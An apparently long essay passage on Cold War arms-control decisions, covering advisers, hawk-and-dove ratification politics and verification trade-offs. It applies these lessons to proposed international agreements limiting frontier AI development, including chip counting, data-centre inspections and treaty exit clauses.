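It is hard to find a leader who came to see the problem differently and kept the new view. Eisenhower comes closest. In 1954 he worried about looking like a warmonger, but by 1958 he was objecting to an endless arms race. He was still making concessions in early 1960, before the U-2 affair wrecked the Paris summit. Most of the others who changed their minds were officials, such as Stimson in 1945 and perhaps some of the Chinese officers who worked on the test ban.

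The treaties' terms were more alike than the leaders' motives. Leaders could usually sign without giving up what their armed forces most wanted to keep. The test ban let the Americans go on testing underground, the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the nuclear powers their arsenals, and the agreements of 1972 allowed more warheads on each missile. Chinese scientists got time for a last series of tests. The INF Treaty is a partial exception, since Weinberger had wanted the missiles it abolished, but it didn't cover missiles on ships and submarines. This pattern supports the objection in *The Purposes of Arms Control* to treating negotiations as evidence that states have become more cooperative.

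### What the advisers did

Advisers designed plans, vouched for their safety, carried messages between leaders and blocked proposals they disliked. Every American treaty in the table that took effect had the support of someone sceptics trusted on defence. Private messengers helped with most of these treaties, while an adviser's original plan mattered less often.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the most elaborate plan of the period, failed, while the zero option, a single sentence by comparison, became the core of a treaty. In *No Losers*, Perkovich suggests that Richard Perle persuaded Reagan to propose the zero option partly because hawkish governments must sometimes appear to pursue arms control before Congress will pay for new weapons. Treaty design helped most when it set limits the armed forces could accept, as when McCone suggested in 1959 that atmospheric tests be banned to protect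 underground ones.

The people who vouched for a treaty had seldom written it. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs endorsed the test ban with conditions. The committee that recommended a non-proliferation treaty to Johnson included a former commander of NATO's forces. Laird backed Nixon on both biological weapons and missiles. Reagan could vouch for the INF Treaty himself.

Winning trust at home can make a treaty harder to negotiate abroad. Truman chose Baruch because senators trusted him, but Baruch's public insistence on penalties gave the Soviets another reason to refuse. Harriman in 1963 and Kissinger in 1971 could explore concessions in private. But private talks were not enough without terms that both sides could accept, as Cousins had found when he tried to settle the number of inspections.

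The opponents usually had expertise of their own. Groves, Strauss and Teller knew far more about nuclear weapons than the presidents they advised, so a president could not overrule them just by appealing to expertise. He had to find other experts or give the opponents something. Some opponents, including Strauss and Weinberger, had also left their posts by the time the president acted.

Experts could also change what governments thought arms control was for. The political scientist Emanuel Adler argued this in his 1992 article *The Emergence of Cooperation*. He traced the theory behind the ABM Treaty to an epistemic community of American strategists and scientists who, around 1960, worked out how rivals could make deterrence more stable by limiting certain weapons. Members of this network brought the theory into Kennedy's government, and it later reached Soviet experts through unofficial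 conferences and then official talks. Adler thought good ideas were not enough, because politicians have to select them and may do so for reasons of their own.

Panofsky's meetings with Chinese weapons scientists show the same kind of transmission. The ABM Treaty is a weaker example than Adler suggests, because Laird and Packard had accepted a low limit on missile defence without accepting the theory behind it. The network gave officials a vocabulary for negotiating, but it probably did less to make them want a treaty.

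### Why a hawk's endorsement persuades

Most senators cannot judge whether a rival will keep a treaty, and voters know even less, so both have to go by who supports it. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, summarises the usual argument for why a hawk's support is more convincing than a dove's. A hawk would rather confront the rival, so one who proposes a treaty has probably seen good reasons for it, whereas a dove may support it only out of a preference for cooperation.

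In an example with invented numbers, a senator thinks a treaty is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and knows how often certain colleagues have backed safe treaties and unsafe ones.

| Colleague | Backs safe treaties | Backs unsafe treaties | Chance the treaty is safe, given an endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| Dove | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Hawk who rejects almost everything | 20% | 1% | 95% |

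Out of 100 safe and 100 unsafe treaties, the ordinary hawk would back 90 safe ones and 20 unsafe ones. A treaty with that hawk's support is therefore safe in 90 cases out of 110, or about 82 per cent. The dove would back 95 safe ones and 80 unsafe ones, so a treaty with the dove's support is safe in 95 cases out of 175, or about 54 per cent. That is hardly better than the senator's first guess, because the dove also backs most of the unsafe treaties.

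A hawk who rejects almost every treaty is the most persuasive supporter of one, but that hawk's opposition is weak evidence that a treaty is unsafe. It lowers the chance that the treaty is safe only from 50 to 45 per cent, while an ordinary hawk's opposition lowers it to 11 per cent. A senator in 1963 could reasonably have given little weight to Teller's testimony, because Teller had argued against a test ban for years.

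Mattes and Weeks (2018) tested whether the public responds to hawks and doves in this way. In April and May 2017 they told a representative sample of 1,200 US citizens about a fictional President Richards, who faced a tense rivalry with China in the Arctic in 2027. They randomly described him as a hawk or a dove, and as a Democrat or a Republican. Half the respondents read that he had withdrawn troops and cancelled military exercises, and the rest read that he had not changed policy.

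Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, find that a conciliatory gesture toward China raised disapproval of a dovish president by 35 percentage points and of a hawkish one by 12. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage of the gesture, both presidents lost approval, the dove more than the hawk. If China was friendly, the hawk gained approval, but the dove still lost some. The study finds two reasons for the hawk's advantage. Voters are more confident in conciliation when it comes from a hawk, and they start to see the hawk as a moderate.

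President Richards made a one-sided gesture, whereas a treaty obliges the rival to do something in return, so leaders might be penalised less for signing one. The respondents also had to read about the policy, while real voters often ignore arms control. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) cites a Pew survey from December 2010, just before the Senate voted on New START, in which 83 per cent of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about the treaty with Russia.

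Goldfien adds that a hawk's reputation helps only where voters can remove the leader. The generals and party officials who can remove a dictator are usually well informed about foreign affairs, so they don't need to infer the facts from the leader's reputation. A dove in such a system is freer to make peace, and foreign leaders like dealing with someone who wants an agreement. Goldfien's examples of a democratic hawk dealing with an autocratic dove are Reagan and Gorbachev, and Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt, who made peace in the late 1970s. Stalin's refusal also fits the theory. No voter could have stopped him from accepting international control, but he didn't want it.

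Mattes and Weeks (2022), in *Reacting to the Olive Branch*, argue that a hawk who makes a peaceful gesture may also face disadvantages with the rival country that offset the advantage at home. After Reagan's conciliatory speech in January 1984, Moscow took a year to agree to new talks, though the American missiles then arriving in Europe would be enough to explain the delay.

### The price a dove pays

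Doves have also won ratification, but Kreps and colleagues argue that they have to give up more to get it. They write that if Hubert Humphrey had beaten Nixon in 1968, he could also have gone to China, but "his ticket would have been more expensive". They call this difference a ratification premium.

In their model, politicians care about the resources left after military spending and about the share of some international prize that military strength can win. Let m be the share of resources that their country spends on its military, f the share that the rival spends, and g the value a politician puts on the prize. The politician's payoff is

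(1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

A hawk has a high g. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives the politician's preferred spending, √(g × f) − f. Suppose the rival spends 10 per cent of its resources. A hawk with a g of 0.9 then wants to spend 20 per cent, and a dove with a g of 0.4 wants to spend 10 per cent. If the country now spends 20 per cent, the dove would like to halve that even if the rival cuts nothing. Senators therefore know that a dovish president might sign a treaty while expecting the rival to break it.

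The president can reassure them through a senator who specialises in defence, has the same information as the president, and would never accept cuts if the rival were going to cheat. Such specialists tend to be hawks, and may dislike deep cuts even when the cuts are safe. The president therefore has to win their support, usually by spending more on forces the treaty does not cover.

In the model, other senators can learn about a treaty's safety from a specialist's endorsement even if the specialist received something in return for it. The specialist would demand more to endorse an unsafe treaty, and the other senators can see how much was given. This is the weakest step in the argument, because real senators may not know how much a specialist would demand to endorse a safe treaty.

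Kreps and colleagues list 15 major arms treaties between Washington and Moscow since 1945, including some that other countries also signed. Republican presidents signed nine, and the Senate eventually approved all of them. Democrats signed six, two of which failed to win approval. Fifteen treaties are too few to show that the two parties succeed at different rates, so they compare what presidents had to concede to get similar treaties approved.

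In 2002 George W. Bush signed a treaty limiting each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads. The Senate approved it unanimously, although the treaty relied on inspections from an older treaty and did not require either side to destroy any warheads. In 2010 Barack Obama signed New START, which set a limit of 1,550 and new inspection rules but was otherwise similar. He needed at least nine Republican votes. His officials contacted Jon Kyl, the leading Republican sceptic, at least thirty times, and Obama promised $80 billion, later $85 billion, to modernise nuclear weapons over ten years. Kyl still withdrew his support, but Bob Corker, another conservative, backed the treaty, and it passed by 71 votes to 26.

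The comparison is imperfect because Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, which gave senators more reason to distrust it. American politics had also become more partisan. Among Republican senators who voted on each treaty, 76 per cent supported the test ban in 1963 and 91 per cent supported the INF Treaty, but only 32 per cent supported New START.

By the standard of Kreps and colleagues, Nixon conceded little in 1972, even though he agreed to the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. Kissinger later said these were steps the administration was "determined to do anyway". According to Perkovich, Senator Stuart Symington complained at the time that the government was using the talks to "sandbag the Congress" into buying more weapons. If he was right, the weapons were part of what Nixon wanted from the talks.

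In *Overselling and Underperforming*, a critique of arms control, Trachtenberg (2021) notes that Nixon's and Carter's governments both said their agreements were good for American security only if new weapons went ahead. A hawk's treaty and a dove's may therefore leave the country with similar forces. The main difference is whether the president wanted the new weapons.

The Chinese laboratories' last series of tests suggests that something like this premium also exists in autocracies. If Goldfien is right, a hawkish reputation would not have helped China's leaders persuade their own generals.

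### How much inspectors may see

Domestic support helps little if the rivals can't check a treaty safely. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) offer a general theory of the conflict between openness and security that helped defeat the 1946 plans. They ask why arms control deals are rare when arms races are expensive and a deal that fixed the same balance of power at lower cost should suit both sides. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain it, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go everywhere.

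In their model, one state might arm in secret and a rival watches it. For a deal to work, the rival must be likely enough to catch cheating to deter it. But what the rival learns from watching must not help it so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal.

Another invented example shows how the requirements can conflict. Suppose a state spends 1 unit on secret arming, which has a one-in-five chance of success, and success is worth 20 units. The expected gain from cheating is then 3 units, before counting any lost reward. The state loses a reward of 10 units if its rival finds out. The rival always finds out when the new weapons appear, and otherwise finds out only through monitoring. To make cheating unprofitable, monitoring must catch at least one in eight of the attempts that have not yet produced a weapon. If success were worth 40 units, monitoring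 would have to catch five in eight.

Suppose that any monitoring good enough to catch more than half of these attempts would also show the rival where to strike. The two states could then agree to limit the less valuable weapon but not the one worth 40 units, even though both states would benefit from limiting it too.

Sometimes a state can check compliance with a treaty through its own intelligence, without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why the great powers limited battleships between the world wars but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies could see it. Civilian aircraft factories could switch quickly to bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain resisted inspection because it would have revealed how few military supplies the country had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the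 "bareness of the cupboard". In the Cold War, a proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but the similar SALT talks succeeded after satellites had improved.

Iraq is their most extreme example of the conflict. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the office that ran his personal security, while the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

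Better inspection design can reduce the risk. The INF missiles were mobile, so satellites could not track them reliably. Early in the talks the Americans demanded "anytime anywhere" inspections, but they later decided they could not accept them themselves. From 1986 they worked on a narrower plan, with access to a single missile factory and a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones.

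The theory can account for the Biological Weapons Convention, even though both superpowers signed a ban that neither could check. The model excludes states that do not want to arm, and by 1969 Nixon saw little use for biological weapons. The Soviet Union did want them, and it cheated, as the theory predicts when nobody can check compliance.

Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* objects that verification matters only once both sides are open to a deal. Trachtenberg (2025) goes further in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, arguing that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the order that Washington calls stable.

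Trachtenberg's conclusion is too strong. In Coe and Vaynman's model, even a hostile state will comply if its rival is likely enough to catch it cheating, and the Soviet Union hardly shared American aims when it signed the ABM Treaty. Moscow later broke that treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, but according to Perkovich it then corrected the violation.

Perry World House has the better objection, because a leader's willingness to make a treaty can affect how dangerous inspections appear. Soviet missile factories probably held much the same secrets in 1987 as in 1983. But by 1987, according to Coe and Vaynman's own evidence, political leaders in Moscow had decided that their generals were protecting waste and incompetence more than military strength. Leaders who did not want a treaty would have had less reason to question the generals.

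### Three cases in which the same ingredients failed

Most of these leaders are in the table because they eventually backed a limit, but shocks, expert reports and sympathetic presidents may be just as common when no treaty follows. We can at least use failed cases to test whether any of these factors is enough to produce a treaty.

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and Truman had to decide whether to respond with a programme to build a hydrogen bomb. That October the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer and including Conant, Rabi and DuBridge, unanimously recommended against a crash programme. Rabi and the physicist Enrico Fermi wanted the United States to invite other countries to pledge not to develop the weapon, and thought that instruments outside a country would probably detect a test inside it. But Strauss, Teller, Lawrence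 and the Joint Chiefs pressed for the bomb. On 31 January 1950 Truman decided to go ahead.

Truman had both a severe shock and agreement among his official scientific advisers, but he still chose to build the hydrogen bomb. The advisers had a way to verify restraint without inspectors, but the military did not support them, and after the Baruch Plan failed, few officials expected Stalin to keep a promise. The fear that the Soviets would build the bomb first was a better reason to go ahead than to wait.

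Jimmy Carter was as willing to pursue arms control as any leader has been. In his inaugural address in 1977 he promised to move towards eliminating all nuclear weapons, and within days he asked for a study of deep cuts. He also cancelled the B-1 bomber, which strengthened his reputation for being soft on defence. American Diplomacy's *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (1996) concludes that gradual steps would have been more likely to succeed than the rapid progress he wanted. He did not sign the second missile treaty, SALT II, until June 1979.

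Before the signing, a White House aide calculated that Carter needed to win over 20 of the 24 undecided senators. Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich, and Howard Baker, the Republican leader, also opposed it. Carter turned to Sam Nunn, a conservative Democrat whose lead others followed on defence. Nunn wanted military spending to rise by at least 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while Carter had asked for 3. On 12 December Carter announced a rise of about 4 per cent.

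Kreps and colleagues think Carter came close to getting the treaty ratified. The Foreign Relations Committee had approved it by nine votes to six, and Dan Caldwell, a political scientist they cite, believes the full Senate would have ratified it in August. But a dispute over a Soviet brigade in Cuba had delayed the hearings, and at the end of December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The invasion gave senators much more reason to think the treaty unsafe, and Carter withdrew it. Reagan had condemned the treaty, but his government at first kept to its terms.

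Bill Clinton's failure is harder to blame on events abroad. He signed the comprehensive test ban in September 1996. He had agreed to a large increase in funding for the nuclear weapons laboratories to get their directors' support. The programme that followed paid the laboratories 4.5 billion dollars a year to keep warheads reliable without testing. When the directors testified to the Senate in October 1999, they did not endorse the treaty. Perkovich writes that one director, Paul Robinson, infuriated the White House with his testimony.

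Every Democrat who voted supported the treaty, but only 7 per cent of Republicans did, and it lost by 48 votes to 51. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs had endorsed the limited ban at the same time as they stated their conditions, before the Senate voted. Clinton funded the laboratories first and then could not make their directors keep their side of the bargain. Even a firm endorsement from them might not have been enough, because he was 18 votes short of two thirds.

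## How far the nuclear cases apply to AI

Certain conditions usually made it easier for leaders to accept limits on nuclear, biological and missile programmes. They could see the danger, or their rival was as exposed to it as they were, or they could check compliance from outside. Sometimes the weapon added little to their power, or experts could reassure them. AI differs from nuclear technology in ways that affect all of these conditions, and scholars disagree about whether the comparison is worth making.

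### The dispute over the analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Researchers regularly acknowledge large differences between the two technologies, but Hatz finds that they still use the comparison in ways that don't require a close likeness. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, look for mistakes to avoid, and cite the radical plans of the 1940s to get equally radical plans taken seriously today. The differences can also be instructive. Researchers who asked why the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would not work on software concluded that governments should monitor computer chips instead.

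Hatz's review included only works that drew on a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI, so it tends to leave out people who considered the analogy and gave up on it. The review is therefore good evidence of how scholars use the analogy, but not of whether their proposals would work.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, think the analogy does harm. They describe the non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works because nobody can build a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium. They see no equivalent for AI. Smugglers have taken advanced chips to China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the need for chips. In their view, pursuing an "IAEA for AI" takes time away from more practical work on standards, like the work countries already do for civil aviation.

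The critics have a good case against copying nuclear institutions for AI, but Hatz doesn't recommend copying the IAEA either, so the two sides are closer than they look. Whether a treaty covers missiles or AI models, a president needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate and distrusts the rival country. Evidence about how leaders decide should therefore apply to AI better than evidence about how the IAEA works.

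### A danger leaders can see

When governments first discussed controlling the bomb, it had just destroyed two cities at the end of a catastrophic war. Zaidi and Dafoe count this among the main differences from AI, whose accident risks are more "theory dependent" and can sound far-fetched. A leader who limits AI visibly burdens companies to prevent a harm that few voters can picture and that they will never see if the limit works. The attack on Hugging Face gave leaders a concrete example in 2026, but it was not comparable to Hiroshima.

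Chatham House, a research institute in London, suggests that lasting rules for AI may emerge only after a crisis, once inaction is clearly worse than coordination. The nuclear record only partly supports this, since shocks sometimes pushed leaders towards an arms race instead. After an AI disaster, leaders might agree on limits, or they might blame each other's models and race harder.

Nixon gave up biological weapons without a disaster to prompt him. Meselson argued at the time that a rich country should not create a cheap strategic weapon that others could copy. That argument fits AI rather well, because many models only one generation behind the best are free to download, as Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb*. But AI differs once a model has been released, because no president can recall a model that thousands of people have copied, whereas Nixon could destroy his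 stocks.

### A rival who is equally exposed

In a 2025 RAND study that Hatz summarises, Boudreaux and colleagues compare the failed Baruch Plan of 1946 with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Soviet leaders saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. By the 1960s each superpower could devastate the other, and both would lose if more countries got nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the treaty became possible only under this mutual vulnerability. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until those powers share an idea of what stability would mean and what they would gain from restraint.

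The dates fit the argument, but they also show that the United States became vulnerable while its arsenal was still ahead. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) cites an American intelligence estimate from 1962 that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike. Vulnerability was not enough by itself, since the superpowers spent several more years arguing over West Germany. Nixon did not need it to give up biological weapons. Vulnerability probably matters most when a treaty restrains weapons that a country relies on, or when rivals have to act together against third countries.

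AI might threaten two countries more than they threaten each other. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that mass unemployment, AI-assisted terrorism and rogue AI agents would cause turmoil everywhere, whichever country built the models. A leader who believed this would have a reason to accept limits on AI even if their country were the stronger one.

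The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, expects an agreement to hurt the United States more than China. It argues that American law would hold the United States to the rules while the Chinese Communist Party made sure China broke them, and that a country that is behind benefits when everyone else slows down. This is a fair warning about China's incentives, but the institute assumes that the main danger is the other country's strength. If developers can lose control of their models, a Chinese laboratory that secretly broke the rules would endanger China too.

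Some strategists want to create mutual vulnerability deliberately. Hendrycks and colleagues propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each power would sabotage any rival that tried to dominate through AI. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND analyst objects that the threat is not credible because neither side could carry out the necessary strikes without using nuclear weapons. Also, while nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so a government would have to act on a guess about how close the rival was.

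### How much a leader would give up

A country that can survive a first strike and still retaliate gains much less from each further warhead. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the strategic value of nuclear weapons therefore levels off, while the value of AI has no obvious plateau. This may be the most important difference for a pragmatic leader. Nixon could accept a limit on launchers because he already had enough to deter an attack. A president who signs a treaty to stop the training of larger models does not know what the next model could have done, and so cannot tell how much the country is giving up.

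Nuclear weapons may limit how much power a country gains from leading in AI. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that advanced AI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. Sam Winter-Levy similarly told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that fear of nuclear reprisal would keep even a much more advanced country from dominating its rivals. If they are right, the country that is ahead loses less by slowing down than its leaders may think. They would be wrong if, for example, AI made it possible to find every missile submarine.

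The economic cost of a limit is also much higher for AI. In the 1940s nuclear energy had no proven commercial value and governments controlled the technology. AI is already a major industry, and Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 while governments built two. A leader who backs an AI treaty may therefore face opposition from companies, which Truman did not. Kennedy won his generals' support with money and underground tests, which the treaty did not restrict. AI companies are harder to win over this way because they want to build and sell more capable models, which a treaty would restrict.

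But some of the industry wants limits. On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request, according to Choussat and Khoja. Companies that fear losing ground to one another may prefer a rule that binds them all. A president would still have to be able to enforce the rule at home before promising it to China. The Outer Space Treaty offers a precedent, because it makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space.

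Nixon lost little by giving up biological weapons because he had nuclear weapons. Nothing could replace AI as a whole in this way, but some uses of it add little to a country's power. Klyman and Piliero therefore want governments to limit behaviour instead of technology. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi promised not to steal intellectual property by hacking, though both countries could still do it. Klyman and Piliero propose a similar statement on using AI in influence operations. They also cite the American-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricts dangerous manoeuvres but not ships. They suggest adapting its system of advance notice to cover AI incidents and the start of large training runs.

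Agreements on how governments use AI are easier to sign than technical limits and do not go out of date as quickly. They could reduce misuse by governments, but they would not stop a developer from building a model that then escaped the developer's control.

### What inspectors could count

Kissinger and Allison contrast nuclear weapons, which are physical objects that inspectors can count, with AI, whose main advances happen in people's minds. More recent proposals are based on the fact that frontier AI also needs physical objects. Companies train their models on many thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML.

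| What inspectors would check | What they could establish | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers' production and sales records | How many advanced chips a country should have | Smuggled chips and hidden factories |
| Gates and cameras at data centres | Whether anyone adds, removes or swaps chips | What the chips are computing |
| Restrictions on how chips connect and calculate | Whether they could do large-scale training | Smaller training runs that use better algorithms |
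| Chips and racks chosen at random | Whether anyone has tampered with remote monitoring | Sites that nobody declared |
| Company logs, code and staff | What researchers are working on | Work done elsewhere |

Monitoring the gates of data centres has the closest nuclear precedent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that countries jointly watch everything that enters or leaves a data centre, as American and Soviet inspectors watched missile factories. It rates this as highly feasible within two years, partly because data centres already have fences and cameras. Inferring what a centre is doing from its power use would be harder if the centre mixed old and new chips, or AI chips with other kinds.

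Counting chips can give countries time to catch a treaty violation, but more efficient training methods shorten that time even if the count stays accurate. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that sales records show a million advanced chips in a country and inspectors find 970,000. If a forbidden training run would take 100,000 chips three months, the missing 30,000 could do the same work in about ten, which would give other countries some time to find them. If researchers discovered a method that needs half as much computing, the hidden run would take only five months.

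### What they could not see

A chip looks the same from outside whether it is training a new model or using an existing one to answer questions. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues address this problem in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large-scale training and dangerous research. The coalition's technical body could limit how fast chips exchange data. This would hinder the training of large models, which requires a great deal of communication among chips, but allow chips to keep answering users, which requires less. If the body still could not tell what the chips were doing, their owners would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

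A researcher can memorize an algorithm, and anyone who obtains a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can copy them. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that inspectors could tell a banned SS-20 nuclear missile from a similar permitted missile by measuring neutrons. Both sides could accept this measurement as objective. No comparable test can show in advance that a model is dangerous. Researchers are studying how models work internally, but their methods do not yet give conclusive evidence.

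Choussat and Khoja would solve the problem by putting American and Chinese inspectors inside companies in the other country. The inspectors would get read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of computing use, and could walk through laboratories and data centres and question employees. Companies already record much of this information, and inspectors could use AI to search it for violations. They could then enforce fairly specific rules, such as a ban on AI systems designing better AI systems on their own, while allowing work on medicine or safety.

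This would probably catch a large forbidden project at a company under inspection, but it would also make the conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman describe much worse. Choussat and Khoja answer that the secrets leak anyway, through spies, hackers and employees who change jobs. That is partly true, but a leader may tolerate some theft and still refuse to hand over the rest. Choussat and Khoja also point out that Americans and Russians inspected each other's military bases for more than two decades. But those inspectors could count missiles without learning how to build them, while an inspector who reads a company's code and logs learns much of what makes its models good.

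Chatham House thinks that China cannot accept outside access to its model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no incentive to let a treaty constrain an industry it can regulate itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes inspecting only the largest clusters of chips. Inspectors would open a few randomly chosen racks to check whether anyone had tampered with remote monitoring. This would be easier to accept because inspectors would learn much less than they would inside a laboratory, but it would leave algorithms unmonitored.

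### Experts who agree

Experts rarely agreed in the nuclear cases either. Bethe and Teller gave opposite advice on the test ban, and Eisenhower acted anyway because Bethe's group had answered the narrow questions of whether the United States was ahead and whether it could detect cheating.

AI experts disagree more than nuclear experts did in 1958. Nobody then doubted that hydrogen bombs worked, but AI experts disagree about whether the main danger exists. Leading scientists from both the United States and China have signed a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, while Horowitz and Kahn call superintelligence an "ambiguous and unproven concept".

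A president could still ask a narrower question, such as how large a training run China could hide and for how long. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to take a leading role in this kind of work, since arms control specialists cannot do it alone. But many of the best-informed researchers work for companies that a treaty would restrict, much as Teller and Lawrence were tied to the weapons programme. A leader would need some advisers who knew the technology equally well but had less at stake.

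### Negotiating while the technology changes

Eighteen years passed between Hiroshima and the first nuclear test treaty, and negotiations took up more than eight of them. Kissinger and Allison think AI is advancing too fast for such long talks. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Eight years of talks would last about fourteen times as long as that lead. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so the facilities that negotiators were discussing could change before their next meeting.

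Governments have sometimes moved quickly. Harriman finished negotiating the test ban in Moscow in ten days, and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty less than ten months after he separated it from missile defence. Nixon announced his decision on biological weapons just under seven months after Laird's request. Most of the delay in the nuclear talks came from disagreement over terms and slow progress in the science of detecting tests, not from drafting.

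AI negotiators could therefore save time by testing inspection methods before leaders want a treaty. Mauricio Baker, whose 2023 study of nuclear verification Hatz discusses, thinks the difficulties could be reduced to a level nuclear negotiators have managed, provided governments focus on chips and develop the methods early. Choussat and Khoja think human inspectors could start without any new technology. Negotiators would still have to agree on what the inspectors may read.

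The speed of technical change also affects what a treaty should limit. The Interim Agreement of 1972 limited the number of missile launchers just as extra warheads on each missile were making that number less meaningful. As algorithms improved, a fixed limit on computing power would lose its meaning in much the same way, so the parties would need a quick way to revise it.

### How an agreement would end

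A leader who might be giving up large benefits will want to know how long the limits would last. Finke examined how earlier agreements handled this, including the Washington Naval Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the ABM Treaty and the Paris Agreement on climate change. None of them set out conditions for ending the whole agreement once the parties had achieved their purpose. Their exit provisions mostly dealt with a country that wanted to leave early.

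Finke assumes an agreement between China and the NATO countries that caps the computing power used to train a model. The cap would rise in steps as the parties met certain conditions. Finke says a good condition should, in order of importance, reflect the real level of risk, leave governments enough freedom, be easy to verify and have worked in earlier treaties. These aims conflict. For example, everyone can tell when a date has passed, but that doesn't show whether AI has become safe. A council of experts could judge the risk better, but governments might disagree with its verdict and resent being bound by it.

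Finke recommends a compromise. The cap would stay in place for a fixed period, and a new organisation, set up at the start, would then specify the conditions for safe development. This resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose parties agreed to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. The compromise would let leaders sign before scientists had settled what safety requires. But it would also postpone the parties' hardest disagreement, and companies that expected the cap to end could spend the period preparing to race.

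Countries could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke is thinking of a country outside the agreement that gets enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre. If construction takes at least four months, the members can leave in time to stay ahead. In a sample of 86 international agreements, 28 per cent had notice periods of four months or less.

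The four-month notice period would give less protection against a member that had prepared in secret. That member could build its data centre before giving notice and start training as soon as the period ended, while its rivals were still building theirs. An exit clause that reassures one leader about signing may therefore worry the other, and the two would have to negotiate the length of the notice period together with the inspections.

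Finke also assumes that governments entering an agreement would take the risk from AI as seriously as their predecessors took nuclear war in the 1960s. Trump does not appear to take it that seriously. Leaders who doubted the danger would probably insist on easier exits and shorter periods than Finke recommends, and such an agreement would restrain them less.

### Which lessons carry over

The lessons about domestic politics apply best to AI. Senators understand AI models no better than they understood missiles, so they will again rely on colleagues they trust. A president who wants an AI treaty still needs support from someone known for distrusting China, and would probably have to offer something in return. That might be more funding for military AI outside the treaty, or for safeguards on the chips the treaty covers.

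The lesson of the Baruch Plan also applies to AI. As Boudreaux and colleagues argue, a rival will not regard a proposal as fair if it locks in the other side's lead. But American presidents have often liked treaties because they preserve an American lead. A halt to nuclear testing could do this because Soviet designers needed tests to catch up. A cap on AI training, however, would let Chinese companies keep improving until they caught up with American companies at the cap. A president who wanted to preserve a lead would prefer to limit the number of chips each country had, which China would probably refuse.

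Past leaders also drew lines that let their armed forces keep what they valued most. The line between nuclear tests above and below ground was easy to understand and fairly easy to check. Klyman and Piliero see no such line in AI, because a system that helps design medicines might also help someone make a nerve agent. A cap on the size of training runs is easier to define, but it would restrict useful models along with dangerous ones.

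The nuclear record gives the least guidance on preventing a technology that does not yet exist. The test ban, the missile treaties and the Biological Weapons Convention limited things the United States had already built or done. Kissinger and Allison write that no great power has ever forgone a new technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. Truman could have forgone the hydrogen bomb in 1950, but he went ahead with it. The Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone relied on them, but countries with long-range missiles had little need for such weapons. A treaty against superintelligence would require leaders to give up something that might be far more valuable than weapons in orbit, without knowing whether it could be built.

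How long nuclear methods remain relevant to AI will depend partly on how much dangerous systems cost to build. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) argues that a broad international structure like the nuclear one may suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to acquire and dependent on physical equipment that governments can monitor. If dangerous AI becomes easily accessible, he considers the rules for genetic engineering a better model. Training frontier models still requires expensive equipment that governments can monitor, but each improvement in algorithms lets more people reach the same capability with fewer chips.
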